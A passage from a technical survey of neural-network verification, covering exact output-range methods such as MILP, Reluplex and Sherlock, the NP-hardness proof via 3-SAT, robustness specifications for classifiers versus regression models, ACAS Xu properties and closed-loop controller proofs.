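When t = 0, the neuron is on, because the first two inequalities force a = z and the third requires z ≥ 0. When t = 1, the neuron is off, because the last two force a = 0 and the first requires z ≤ 0. The constant M is large enough that the inequalities never exclude a value the neuron can take. Maximizing and minimizing the output under these constraints gives its exact range.

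The solver starts by letting every t take any value from 0 to 1. This makes the problem an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly, and its maximum is never below the true maximum. In the example, if M is matched to each neuron's limits, this first maximum is 4/3, at x = 1 with t₁ = 1/3. Since t₁ must be 0 or 1, the solver tries both values. With a₁ off, the output cannot exceed 0. With a₁ on, the output is x − a₂, which cannot exceed 1 because a₂ is at least x − 1. The exact maximum is therefore 1. Trying both values of t₂ gives the exact minimum of 0 in the same way.

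An unnecessarily large M makes the search much longer. With M = 100 for both neurons, the first linear program allows an output of 50.5 instead of 4/3, so the solver can rule out far fewer cases early. Dutta and colleagues compute M by interval arithmetic. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that a suitable M is guaranteed to exist only when the specification bounds every input.

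### Why exact ranges can take exponential time

Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem is hard even in simple cases. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into a question about a network's maximum. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause. 3-SAT is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for solving it would give efficient methods for every problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible.

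For n variables, let every input xᵢ run from 0 to 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and let the network compute

g(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ).

For each clause j, sⱼ is the sum of xᵢ for every plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for every negated one. The bracket is the distance between xᵢ and ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. At such inputs, the second sum subtracts 1 for every clause that is false. For the clause above, the term is ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 only if X₃ is true and the other two variables are false. The maximum of g is therefore n/2 if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and less than n/2 if none does. This means that a fast method for computing exact output ranges would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

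The problem is hard even for this network, which has a single hidden layer and one output. It remains hard if a small error is allowed. When each clause contains three different variables and no assignment satisfies every clause, the maximum is at most n/2 − 1, so an upper bound accurate to within any δ below 1 would still determine whether a satisfying assignment exists.

An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues contained a gap. Part of their network was supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it also allowed values in between. They repaired the proof without changing its conclusion. They also showed that the problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because p neurons have at most 2ᵖ on/off settings and each setting leaves only a linear program to solve. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and a trained network may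 be much easier to verify than one built to encode a puzzle.

### Reluplex

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, so they can search for a counterexample. As *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, an ordinary SMT solver treats each ReLU as an either-or choice and may try every combination. Reluplex tries to delay these choices as long as possible.

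Katz and colleagues built Reluplex on the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints that repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex gives each neuron separate variables for its input and output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function. To check whether the example network can output at least 0.5, the search starts at x = 0, where the output is 0. It raises a₁ to 0.5 to reach the target output, but a₁ then no longer matches ReLU(0) = 0. It repairs this by raising the neuron's input, and therefore x, to 0.5. Then x − 1 is −0.5, which is consistent with a₂ = 0, so the search ends without splitting any neuron into on and off cases. Proving that the output never reaches 1.1 takes more work, because the solver has to rule out every combination of on and off neurons.

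In the experiments, Reluplex split a neuron only after five failed repairs. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with the commercial optimizer Gurobi and four SMT solvers on eight problems about whether an ACAS Xu output could reach a given value. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. Gurobi solved three, each within a second, but timed out after four hours on every problem that required splitting. Two of the SMT solvers solved two problems each, and the other two solved none.

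One of the ACAS Xu properties directly limits an output, requiring the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft. Reluplex proved this property for 41 of the 45 networks, in about 110 hours altogether, and timed out on the other four. It rounds its calculations for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding error do not guarantee soundness. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* later reported that a rounding bug had led Reluplex to return false counterexamples for two safe networks.

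### Sherlock: fast search with a proof at the end

Reluplex gives yes-or-no answers, but an engineer often wants the output range itself. In structural design, for instance, a manufacturer may know only that a material's stiffness lies between two values and want the resulting range of stress. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach, which runs one optimization for the minimum and another for the maximum at every point of the structure. With 10,000 points and 100 steps per optimization, this takes two million runs of the surrogate for one set of input intervals.

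Rojas and colleagues estimate the output range with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local peak. It needs only the network's outputs, so it can be used on almost any architecture. They prove that the search converges in the long run, but if it stops after finitely many steps it can, like testing, miss the true maximum and return an interval that is too narrow.

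Dutta and colleagues combined search with proof in a tool called Sherlock. To find an upper bound within a tolerance δ, it repeats these steps:

1. From a starting input, climb to a local peak. Wherever the pattern of on and off neurons stays the same, the network is linear, so a linear program can jump straight to the best input with that pattern.
2. Add δ to the output found there, and ask a MILP solver for any input that reaches this higher value.
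3. If there is one, start climbing again from it. If there is none, the higher value is a proven upper bound.

If δ is 0.05 and the search on the example starts at x = −0.5, the output is 0 and the function is flat there, so climbing can't raise it. The solver then looks for an input with an output of at least 0.05 and might return x = 0.2. From there, a linear program moves to x = 1, where the output is 1. No input reaches 1.05, so Sherlock returns 1.05, which exceeds the true maximum by no more than δ. Each round raises the target by at least δ, so the process always ends. Each search is also easier than full optimization, because the solver can stop at the first input that reaches the target.

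The first experiments used a tolerance of 0.001. On random networks, the number of nonzero weights mattered as much as the number of neurons. With ten inputs and five layers of 50 neurons, Sherlock solved 99 of 100 networks within 20 minutes when 5% of the weights were nonzero, but none when half of the weights were nonzero. It did better on networks trained to imitate known functions of two inputs, taking 1.9 seconds for 100 neurons and just under ten minutes for 1,500. Reluplex, which had to narrow down the range through repeated queries, finished only the two smallest of these six networks within an hour. Dutta and colleagues also bounded a trained controller with three inputs and 500 neurons. Its command lies between −2.68772 and 3.00263 when each state variable is within 0.5 of zero.

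A 2018 experiment compared Sherlock with the MILP solver alone on 16 networks, using a tolerance of 0.05. The table gives single-core computing times for four of the largest networks, each with three inputs.

| Neurons | Sherlock | MILP solver alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2,292 | 8 minutes | 1 hour |
| 3,057 | 1 hour 7 minutes | 15 hours |
| 3,822 | 5 hours 57 minutes | timed out |
| 6,845 | 3 minutes 27 seconds | timed out |

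The largest network was the quickest because the first climb happened to reach the true maximum and the first linear program confirmed it. Size is therefore a poor guide to proof time. On networks with fewer than 1,000 neurons, the MILP solver alone was faster, although both methods took little time.

### Merging neurons

Another way to help a MILP solver is to give it a smaller network. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) merges groups of neurons in a layer and replaces single weights with intervals wide enough to cover every neuron in the group. The resulting interval neural network can produce every output of the original, along with others, so any bound proven for it also holds for the original.

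Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal multiply the weight interval leaving a merged neuron by the number of neurons in the group, so the merged neuron represents the group's average output. If two neurons each output 1 and feed the next layer with weight 1, they contribute 2. Without the extra factor, the merged neuron would contribute only 1, and the bound would be wrong.

Merging neurons can loosen the bound. In the example, a₁ and a₂ have outgoing weights of 1 and −1, so merging them gives a weight that ranges from −2 to 2. The merged neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, so the bound on f becomes −4 to 4, the loosest of all. Neurons with similar weights are much better candidates for merging.

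Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tried the method on an ACAS Xu network that Gurobi could not finish solving in its original form. They tested settings from 2 to 32 merged neurons, with 30 random groupings for each. More merged neurons gave tighter ranges, but the solving time rose steeply. At the coarsest setting, the upper bound varied by a factor of two depending only on which neurons were grouped. They left the choice of a good grouping to future work.

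### Branch and bound on graphics processors

Linear programs are accurate but hard to speed up, because each step of the simplex method depends on the one before. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors (GPUs), and the cases in branch and bound are independent, so a GPU can bound a large batch of them at once. Each bound is somewhat looser than exact optimization would give, but the program can examine many more cases in the same time. The leading verification tools of recent years, such as α-β-CROWN, work this way.

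These programs can split neurons as well as inputs. In the example, splitting a₁ is enough to find the upper limit. If a₁ is on, a₁ = x, and the slope α₂ = 1 gives f ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. If it is off, f ≤ 0. Splitting a₂ is enough to find the lower limit. If a₂ is on, α₁ = 1 gives f ≥ 1, and if it is off, α₁ = 0 gives f ≥ 0. Two cases per limit therefore give the exact range, 0 ≤ f ≤ 1. In larger networks, the bound often has to include the condition that defines each case, such as x ≥ 0. The β in α-β-CROWN stands for the multipliers that add this condition to the bound.

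LeCates and Wu timed their program Luna, which computes α-CROWN bounds without any splitting, on CPUs and on a GPU. For the small ACAS Xu networks, it took an average of 1.4 seconds on CPUs and 3.9 seconds on the GPU. For image classifiers with millions of weights, it finished 170 of 200 cases within five minutes on CPUs and all 200 on the GPU. A small regression network therefore benefits from a GPU only when the search produces many subproblems to bound together. Luna's bounds, like those of other leading tools, are sound only up to rounding error.

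### Smooth activations and products

Exact methods rely on functions made of straight pieces, but the logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent are curved. Dutta and colleagues propose dividing each curve into sections and enclosing each section in a sloping band around a straight line. Each band has a 0-or-1 variable, and these variables must add up to 1, so exactly one band is selected. Sloping bands are far tighter than the boxes Pulina and Tacchella used. Between 0 and 0.5, Pulina and Tacchella's box for the logistic function was 0.125 high, while the curve stays within 0.002 of the straight line joining its endpoints.

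CROWN needs only one line above an activation function's curve and one below it, so it also works for smooth activations without integer variables. Splitting tightens the lines because a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. In general, though, no finite number of splits makes the bounds exact, so the program may never prove a limit that the network only just meets.

Products of two varying quantities need a similar treatment. They appear in physical rules, such as power equals voltage times current, and inside some networks. Suppose a voltage v lies between 40 and 80 volts and a current i between 1 and 3 amperes. Since v − 40, i − 1 and 3 − i are never negative, neither are the products (v − 40)(i − 1) and (v − 40)(3 − i). Multiplying these out gives linear limits on the power:

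v + 40i − 40 ≤ v·i ≤ 3v + 40i − 120.

At 60 volts and 2 amperes, the true power is 120 watts, and the limits on it are 100 and 140 watts. Halving both ranges around this point narrows the limits to 115 and 125 watts, so the error falls to a quarter.

A product of two uncertain quantities can sometimes be replaced with linear expressions. In an interval neural network, an uncertain weight multiplies a neuron's output. Because a ReLU output is never negative, multiplying it by the smallest and largest possible weights gives linear limits on the product. Faza and colleagues study surrogates called DeepONets, which multiply the outputs of two subnetworks. One takes the physical conditions as input and the other takes the location. If the location is known exactly, the second subnetwork's outputs are fixed numbers, so the product is a weighted sum of the first subnetwork's outputs.

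### Few inputs and wide regions

Range problems in engineering often have few inputs, and each can vary over its whole operating range. An image classifier's robustness test has thousands of inputs, one or more for each pixel, and each varies only slightly. Among the benchmarks that LeCates and Wu use, ACAS Xu has 5 varying inputs and a set of networks that approximate controllers has 4, while two sets of image networks have 3,072 and 5,376.

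A wide region makes a single pass less accurate because more neurons are undecided. Katz and colleagues measured the effect on an ACAS Xu network by proving that its advice stays the same when each input changes by up to a given amount. Around one test point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Splitting the region takes less computation when there are few inputs, which is also why Zakrzewski's grids were practical only in that case. ReluVal worked well on ACAS Xu, but on networks that classify handwritten digits from 784 pixels, it always timed out once the allowed change in each pixel became larger.

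The number of inputs also limits how many combinations of on and off neurons can occur. With one input and one hidden layer, each neuron switches at a single point, so evaluating the network at those points and at the two ends of the input interval gives the exact range. In the example, the outputs at −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 0, 1 and 1. With five inputs, a hidden layer of 50 neurons can produce at most about 2.4 million of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) conceivable combinations. Further layers increase the count, but having few inputs still helps.

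For a wide region with few inputs, splitting the inputs and using quick linear bounds on each box is usually the best approach. MILP and Sherlock are good alternatives when the network is small or the engineer wants the range itself. With many inputs and a narrow region, most neurons are already decided, so it makes more sense to split the few that are not. Some regression problems are difficult for both approaches. The Airbus stress surrogate has 216 inputs, and the networks in LeCates and Wu's benchmarks that predict the remaining life of machinery have 400 to 800. If all of these inputs vary widely, there are too many to split and too many undecided neurons for a single pass, so engineers may have to settle for proofs over narrower regions.

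## 2018 to 2022: how classification robustness became the standard problem, and how regression differs

Most verification research in these years dealt with the local robustness of image classifiers, so it sought proofs over narrow regions. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that verification began with controllers for autonomous systems and later turned to robustness.

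### Why the label became the specification

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could change an accurate classifier's answer. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. An image that looks the same should keep its label, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this expectation already amounts to a formal specification. For a classifier f that gives each class a score and picks the highest, it reads

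argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where argmax f(x) is the class with the highest score and ε is the largest change allowed. This is local robustness, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) still defines it this way. Most verifiers measure the change by the pixel that changes most, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), so the "ball" of radius ε around an image is really a box. Other definitions were in circulation, and *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found no consensus among them.

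This definition was very convenient because it doesn't require a full description of correct behavior. Nobody can say in terms of 784 pixel values what makes an image a 7. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, trace the emphasis on local robustness to this difficulty: for images or text, it is often impossible to specify what the network should compute, but local robustness still makes sense. The label supplies the output condition, so any image in a public dataset becomes a test problem as soon as someone picks an ε. No expert on aircraft structures or collision avoidance is needed, and different groups can compare their tools on the same problems.

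The habit of testing verification methods on image classifiers has lasted. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), Zhang, Bandara and colleagues introduce verification with a network whose single numerical output must never fall below −2.5, but they test their method on 690 problems that all come from two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs).

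Even for images, local robustness covers much less than the ideal, which is a proof for every image the network might receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues note that this set of images usually has no precise mathematical definition. Researchers therefore approximate it with small regions around the images they have.

### The two properties side by side

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) defines robustness for both classification and regression models. It covers models built from decision trees, but the definitions also apply to neural networks. The regression definition needs an extra number, δ, for the acceptable change in the output.

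| | Classifier | Regression network |
|---|---|---|
| Output | one score per class; the highest gives the label | one or more quantities with units |
| Condition for every x′ within ε of x | the label at x′ equals the label at x | each output at x′ is within its own δ of the output at x |
| Numbers to choose | ε | ε and a δ for each output |

Since x is fixed, f(x) is a known number, and the regression property is an ordinary range limit from f(x) − δ to f(x) + δ. If a fuel gauge reads 542 kg and δ is 5 kg, its output must stay between 537 and 547 kg. The engineer chooses δ, but the interval is centered on the network's own output, so the limits are the same even if the tank holds 700 kg.

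A classifier has a natural threshold because its label changes when another score overtakes the top one. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) observes that regression has "no natural margins", so somebody has to choose δ. At Airbus, for instance, aircraft structure experts supplied the stress tolerances. Choosing ε takes judgment for both classifiers and regression models. Katz and colleagues found that the provable distance varied from point to point even within one ACAS Xu network, and concluded that engineers would have to set acceptable values individually.

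Output units matter only for regression. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten, or adding a constant to them, leaves every label unchanged. But if a network outputs fuel mass on a scale from 0 to 1 that stands for 0 to 20,000 kg, a tolerance of 5 kg must be entered as 0.00025, and entering 5 would allow any output on the scale. Alberti and colleagues warn that software often rescales a network's inputs outside the file that the verifier reads, so a proof can concern different quantities from the ones the engineer intended. Fixed numerical tolerances cause a similar problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a counterexample in the field's annual competition can earn full points even if its output falls short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁴. That margin is 2 kg on the fuel scale, though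 it hardly matters for an image classifier.

The input regions differ as well, since small balls cover very little of an engineering model's operating domain. With five inputs, a box that extends 1% of each input's range above and below a test point fills 0.02⁵ of the domain, or about 3 parts in a billion. Proofs for 1,000 such boxes would cover at most about 3 millionths of it.

A ten-class classifier has to score the correct class above each of the other nine, but all nine comparisons have the same threshold, so the smallest margin summarizes the result. The Airbus surrogate predicts 81 stresses, each with an upper and a lower limit, which makes 162 conditions. One stress may exceed its limit by a harmless amount while another exceeds a critical limit, and a single margin can't capture that difference unless someone decides how to weight the conditions.

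Finally, acceptable outputs in engineering often depend on the inputs. A fuel estimate has to follow the table as the depth changes, and predicted electrical power has to match the voltage times the current. Other rules, such as monotonicity, compare the outputs at two inputs. Local robustness has no such rules because it requires the same label throughout the ball.

### Where local robustness stops making sense

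A network with a constant output passes every stability test, just as a network that always commands 50% met the valve's limits. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a classifier which always gives the same label is robust at any distance. Stability can also be unrelated to how long a network has trained. Ducoffe and colleagues proved an Airbus surrogate stable at 558 of 1,000 test points after two passes through the training data, and at 552 after 500 passes.

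The opposite problem is more serious for engineering, because an accurate network can fail a robustness check. Between depths of 40 and 50 cm, the fuel table in the earlier example rises by 12 kg per centimeter. Suppose the specification allows the output to change by at most 5 kg when the depth changes by up to 1 cm. The table exceeds this limit everywhere in the interval. A network that met the limit could rise by at most 50 kg over the ten centimeters, 70 kg less than the table, so it would be wrong by at least 35 kg at one end or the other.

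In general, no accurate model can meet the property where the true response is steeper than δ/ε. Here ε could be at most 5/12 cm, or about 4 mm. Raising δ to 12 kg would also remove the contradiction, but in a narrow part of the tank, where the fuel rises by only 2 kg per centimeter, a network six times as steep as the true response would then pass.

Classifiers have a milder version of the problem. A correct classifier fails only near the true boundary between two classes, and most photographs are not close to one. But a classifier that was locally robust at every point of a connected region would have to give the whole region a single label, because points on either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close together. A regression network can satisfy its version of local robustness everywhere and still give different outputs across the region. Katz and colleagues defined such a global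 property for numerical outputs, with a tolerance on how far each score may differ between any two nearby inputs. The property is relational, so proving it takes two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and they managed it only for small networks.

Whether stability is the right requirement depends on what the change in the input represents. If a depth sensor is wrong by 1 cm, the amount of fuel has not changed, so the engineer wants the reading to stay the same, but even an accurate network will be off by 12 kg where the table is steep. If the fuel really is 1 cm deeper there, the reading should rise by 12 kg. Zakrzewski's requirement is then the sensible one, because it compares the network's output at x′ with the true value at x′ instead of with the network's output at x.

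Much of the research on robust regression avoids this conflict by using images. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) predict how far a handwritten digit has been rotated and how old a person in a photograph is. Faint pixel noise changes neither the angle nor the age, so stability is as reasonable a requirement for these outputs as for a label. Their results are little evidence about a surrogate whose inputs are the physical causes of its output.

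### How to score a robust regression network

For classifiers, the standard measure is certified accuracy at radius r. Cohen and colleagues define it as the fraction of test images that the classifier labels correctly and provably keeps labeling the same way within distance r. A constant classifier scores badly because most of its labels are wrong. Researchers only have to choose r, so they can easily compare methods on one dataset.

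Cohen and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The more often that label appears, the larger the radius around the input within which it cannot change. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

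Researchers later carried the technique over to regression, as *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) recounts. The smoothed model g returns the average output over the noisy copies. Zhang and Frank show that an input change of size R moves this average by at most

R·G + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

Here σ is the size of the noise, C is the variance of the noisy outputs and G is the steepness of g at the original input. If the network is linear, C equals σ²G², so the second term is zero and the bound is R·G. A steep response therefore limits the provable radius to δ/G however good the method is, as in the fuel example.

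Zhang and Frank propose three measures:

- *Absolute certified accuracy* is the fraction of test cases that have a prediction within a chosen tolerance of the truth and a certified radius of at least R.
- *Conditional certified accuracy* is the fraction of correct predictions among the cases with a certified radius of at least R.
- *Certified mean error* is the average error of those same cases.

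On 100 rotated digits, with a 10° tolerance for both stability and correctness, the paper's best method had an absolute certified accuracy of 95% at a radius of 0.15, compared with 39% for an earlier method, α-smoothing.

The other two measures can make a method look good even when it certifies very little. At the same radius, a weaker variant scored 100% on conditional accuracy although it certified only about two of the 100 digits. The best method's lowest mean error, 1.94° at a radius of 0.25, is an average over about five digits. Absolute accuracy is the most informative of the three, but it depends on two tolerances. A prediction that starts 10° off and moves another 10° away from the truth still counts as a success, despite being 20° off. For the age task, Zhang and Frank set the stability tolerance at 6 years, and there is no obvious way to tell whether that is stricter than 10°.

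Their certificates are also weaker than the proofs in earlier sections, because they apply to the smoothed average instead of the original network and rely on statistical approximations that are exact only for infinitely many samples. Zhang and Frank attacked 100 of the certified predictions and found a violation inside the certified radius for two.

Other measures leave out either accuracy or a bound on the worst error. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* reports the share of inputs around which a model is stable. Ducoffe (2024), in the slides *Robustness Verification*, calls a similar share "stability accuracy", plots it against ordinary prediction error, and marks one region of the chart "stable but not accurate". *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* measures the typical error on inputs altered by an attack. This accounts for accuracy, but a stronger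 attack might produce larger errors. For an engineer with a trusted reference, Zakrzewski's bound on the worst error in kilograms is easier to interpret than these measures, and it covers the whole operating domain.

### ACAS Xu: trained by regression, used to choose

Julian and colleagues trained the ACAS Xu networks by regression to reproduce a table of scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The networks are used as classifiers, however, because the aircraft follows only the advisory with the best score.

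Ordinary regression training did not reliably preserve the table's choice of advisory. It minimizes the squared error of the scores, and the best two scores are often so close that a small error reverses their order. Networks trained this way reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% by increasing the penalty for underrating the best advisory or overrating any of the others. They did not use a plain classifier because the system needs the values of the scores as well as the chosen advisory.

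In their paper, the highest score is best. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified use the opposite convention, so the lowest score is best. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, which have since become a standard benchmark. Cordeiro and colleagues, who count nine, credit them to the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. Of the ten, only the first bounds an output, while the rest compare outputs with each other.

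| | Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intruder distant and much slower | cost of "clear of conflict" at most 1500 | proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out |
| 2 | same as 1 | "clear of conflict" not the highest cost | proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 | intruder straight ahead, approaching | "clear of conflict" not the lowest | proved for all 42 tested |
| 4 | intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | "clear of conflict" not the lowest | proved for all 42 tested |
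| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | "strong right" lowest | proved |
| 6 | intruder sufficiently far away | "clear of conflict" lowest | proved |
| 7 | large vertical separation | neither strong turn lowest | timed out |
| 8 | large vertical separation, last advisory "weak left" | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" lowest | false |
| 9 | intruder nearby, last advisory "weak right" | "strong left" lowest | proved |
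| 10 | intruder far away | "clear of conflict" lowest | proved |

Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network. Adding 1,000 to all five scores would not affect properties 2 to 10, but it could violate property 1, which depends on the scale of the original table.

Unlike local robustness properties, all ten properties come from knowledge of the task and apply to regions that a person can describe. Property 1, for example, covers every direction and heading of an intruder more than about 17 km away, if the speeds are within its limits. But expert knowledge can be wrong too. Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8 was a real fault, because the network's output did not match the table it was supposed to reproduce.

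### One query for both

Many verification researchers would say the distinction hardly matters, because a solver can handle both kinds of property in the same way. The single positive number that expressed the valve's distance from its limits can also express a label's lead over the other labels, and Zhang and colleagues use this form for both. Alberti and colleagues' formula for the field's standard specification format allows fixed output limits and comparisons between outputs in the same query.

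Properties can also be translated from one kind to the other. *DNNV* (2021) describes a tool that rewrites general properties as local robustness problems, so that verifiers built only for robustness can solve them. Ducoffe turns an output y with limits ymin and ymax into three scores:

s₀ = min(y − ymin, ymax − y), s₁ = ymin − y, s₂ = y − ymax.

For a valve command y with limits of 20% and 90%, the three scores are s₀ = min(y − 20, 90 − y), s₁ = 20 − y and s₂ = y − 90. The command is within its limits exactly when s₀ is the highest. A command of 50% gives scores of 30, −30 and −40, so s₀ is highest. A command of 95% gives −5, −75 and 5, so s₂ is highest. Because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), one more small layer can compute these scores, which turns the network into a three-way classifier. The reverse conversion is just as easy, since comparing two ACAS Xu costs is the same as checking their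 difference against a limit of zero.

The argument is correct for the solver, and it is useful because it lets engineers use attacks and verifiers developed for images. But the translation requires ymin and ymax, and choosing them is the hard part of a regression specification. It also reduces the answer to yes or no. That suits a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong, but valve commands of 90.1% and 100% may have very different consequences even if both violate the specification.

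In ACAS Xu, the choice of advisory can depend on the values of the scores as well as their order. Because the aircraft's sensors are imperfect, the system weights the scores for several possible intruder positions by their probabilities, adds them up and chooses the advisory with the lowest total. Suppose two positions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In the first, "clear of conflict" scores 10 and a left turn scores 11. In the second, they score 50 and 12. The weighted totals are 26 and 11.4, so the aircraft should turn. Now suppose a network outputs 13 instead of 50 but gets every other score right. It still ranks the two advisories correctly in each position, so it would pass any property that only compares them. But the total for "clear of conflict" falls to 11.2, and the aircraft flies straight on.

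## From 2018: controllers, from command limits to closed-loop safety

Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, most neural controllers directly set a quantity such as a valve opening, a steering angle or a dose. The simplest specification for such a network is the actuator's rated range, which an engineer can copy from a data sheet.

### What a proof adds to clipping

Dutta and colleagues recommend proving command limits during design. Monitoring the commands while the machine runs takes computing time, and it may reveal a bad command too late for a smooth recovery. But an engineer could also just clip the command, so that anything above 90% becomes 90% and anything below 20% becomes 20%. Clipping needs almost no computation, and it works for every input, including those outside the region that a proof covers. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* shows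 that two extra ReLU layers can do it inside the network. For a valve command u, they compute

clip(u) = 20 + ReLU(70 − ReLU(90 − u)).

A command of 100 becomes 90, a command of 10 becomes 20, and a command of 50 stays as it is.

With these layers in place, the command limits hold automatically. A proof about the unclipped network is still useful, because it shows whether the clipping ever takes effect. While the command is being clipped, the valve stays at 90% however much the readings change, so the controller can't respond to further heating. Clipping would also hide the fault in the ten-sensor network. And it doesn't ensure that 90% is the right command, which depends on what the machine does next.

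### From one command to a trajectory

Suppose a tank's level is x cm above its target, and each minute the controller changes the level by u cm, so the next deviation is x + u. The network's command u is −x/2, clipped to the range from −1.5 to 1.5. The level starts within 4 cm of the target, and a deviation of more than 5 cm is unsafe.

The obvious calculation adds the range of the command to the range of the level. This puts the level within 5.5 cm of the target after one minute and within 7 cm after two, so it can't prove that the tank is safe. But when the level is 4 cm above the target, the controller gives a command of −1.5, which lowers it to 2.5 cm. Every starting level is actually within 2.5 cm of the target after one minute and within 1.25 cm after two. The calculated range is too wide because it combines a level of +4 with a command of +1.5, which the controller gives only when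 the level is at least 3 cm below the target.

The remedy is to treat the machine's equations as a final layer of the network and bound x + u directly. Unrolling joins several copies of this combined network, one for each time step, to bound a later state. Dutta and colleagues unrolled a nonlinear system with three state variables, starting from a small box of states and following the bounds until every variable was within 0.05 of its target. They replaced the system's equations with a learned model of 300 neurons so that the unrolled loop was an ordinary ReLU network. The bounds therefore apply to the learned model, and engineers would have to allow for its error before applying them to the original equations.

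Unrolled networks quickly become large. The 6,845-neuron network that Sherlock bounded in under four minutes was an unrolled loop, 127 layers deep. To reduce the number of forward steps, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute most steps forward from the starting states and the last few backward from the goal or the unsafe states. They then compare the two results where they meet.

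With disturbances, backward steps have to distinguish states that may reach a target from states that are certain to. If random inflow can shift the tank's level by up to 0.5 cm each minute, any level within 3 cm of the target may be within 1 cm after one minute, but only levels already within 1 cm are certain to be. To prove that a system avoids unsafe states, the backward set has to include every state that may lead to one, and the proof still holds if the set is too large. To prove that the system reaches its goal, the set may include only states that are certain to get there, so an overestimate can make the proof invalid.

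Akinwande and colleagues enclose the machine's nonlinear equations between piecewise linear bounds, so that a MILP solver can handle them together with the network. To find the states that may lead to a target, the solver computes the smallest and largest possible value of each state variable. It first searches the whole operating domain, where the enclosures are loose. The computed values define a box, which becomes the new domain, and the solver repeats the search with tighter enclosures. In a model of an aircraft's orientation, repeating the search shrank the box's volume about 200-fold.

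The table gives computing times in seconds for the largest controller tested on each system.

| System | Steps forward + backward | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, 4 state variables | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Car, 4 state variables | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Aircraft orientation, 6 state variables | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

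A single forward run settles both properties, so its time should be compared with the sum of the last two columns. On that basis, FABRIC is 3.7 times as fast for the car, but it takes about twice as long for the aircraft and almost eight times as long for the cart. If the engineer only needs to prove that the aircraft avoids unsafe states, FABRIC is 1.7 times as fast. The user chooses how many steps to take in each direction, and Akinwande and colleagues have not yet automated that choice.

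### Proofs that cover all future time

Trajectory bounds cover a fixed number of steps, but sometimes a bound on a single step is enough to cover all future time. Without disturbances, any tank level within 4 cm of the target is within 2.5 cm a minute later. Since the new level is also within 4 cm, the same bound applies again every minute, so the level never leaves the 4 cm region, which is therefore called invariant. Because of the 1.5 cm margin, disturbances of up to 1.5 cm a minute could not push the level out either. Without disturbances, the level also converges to the target, because the deviation halves every minute once it is within 3 cm.

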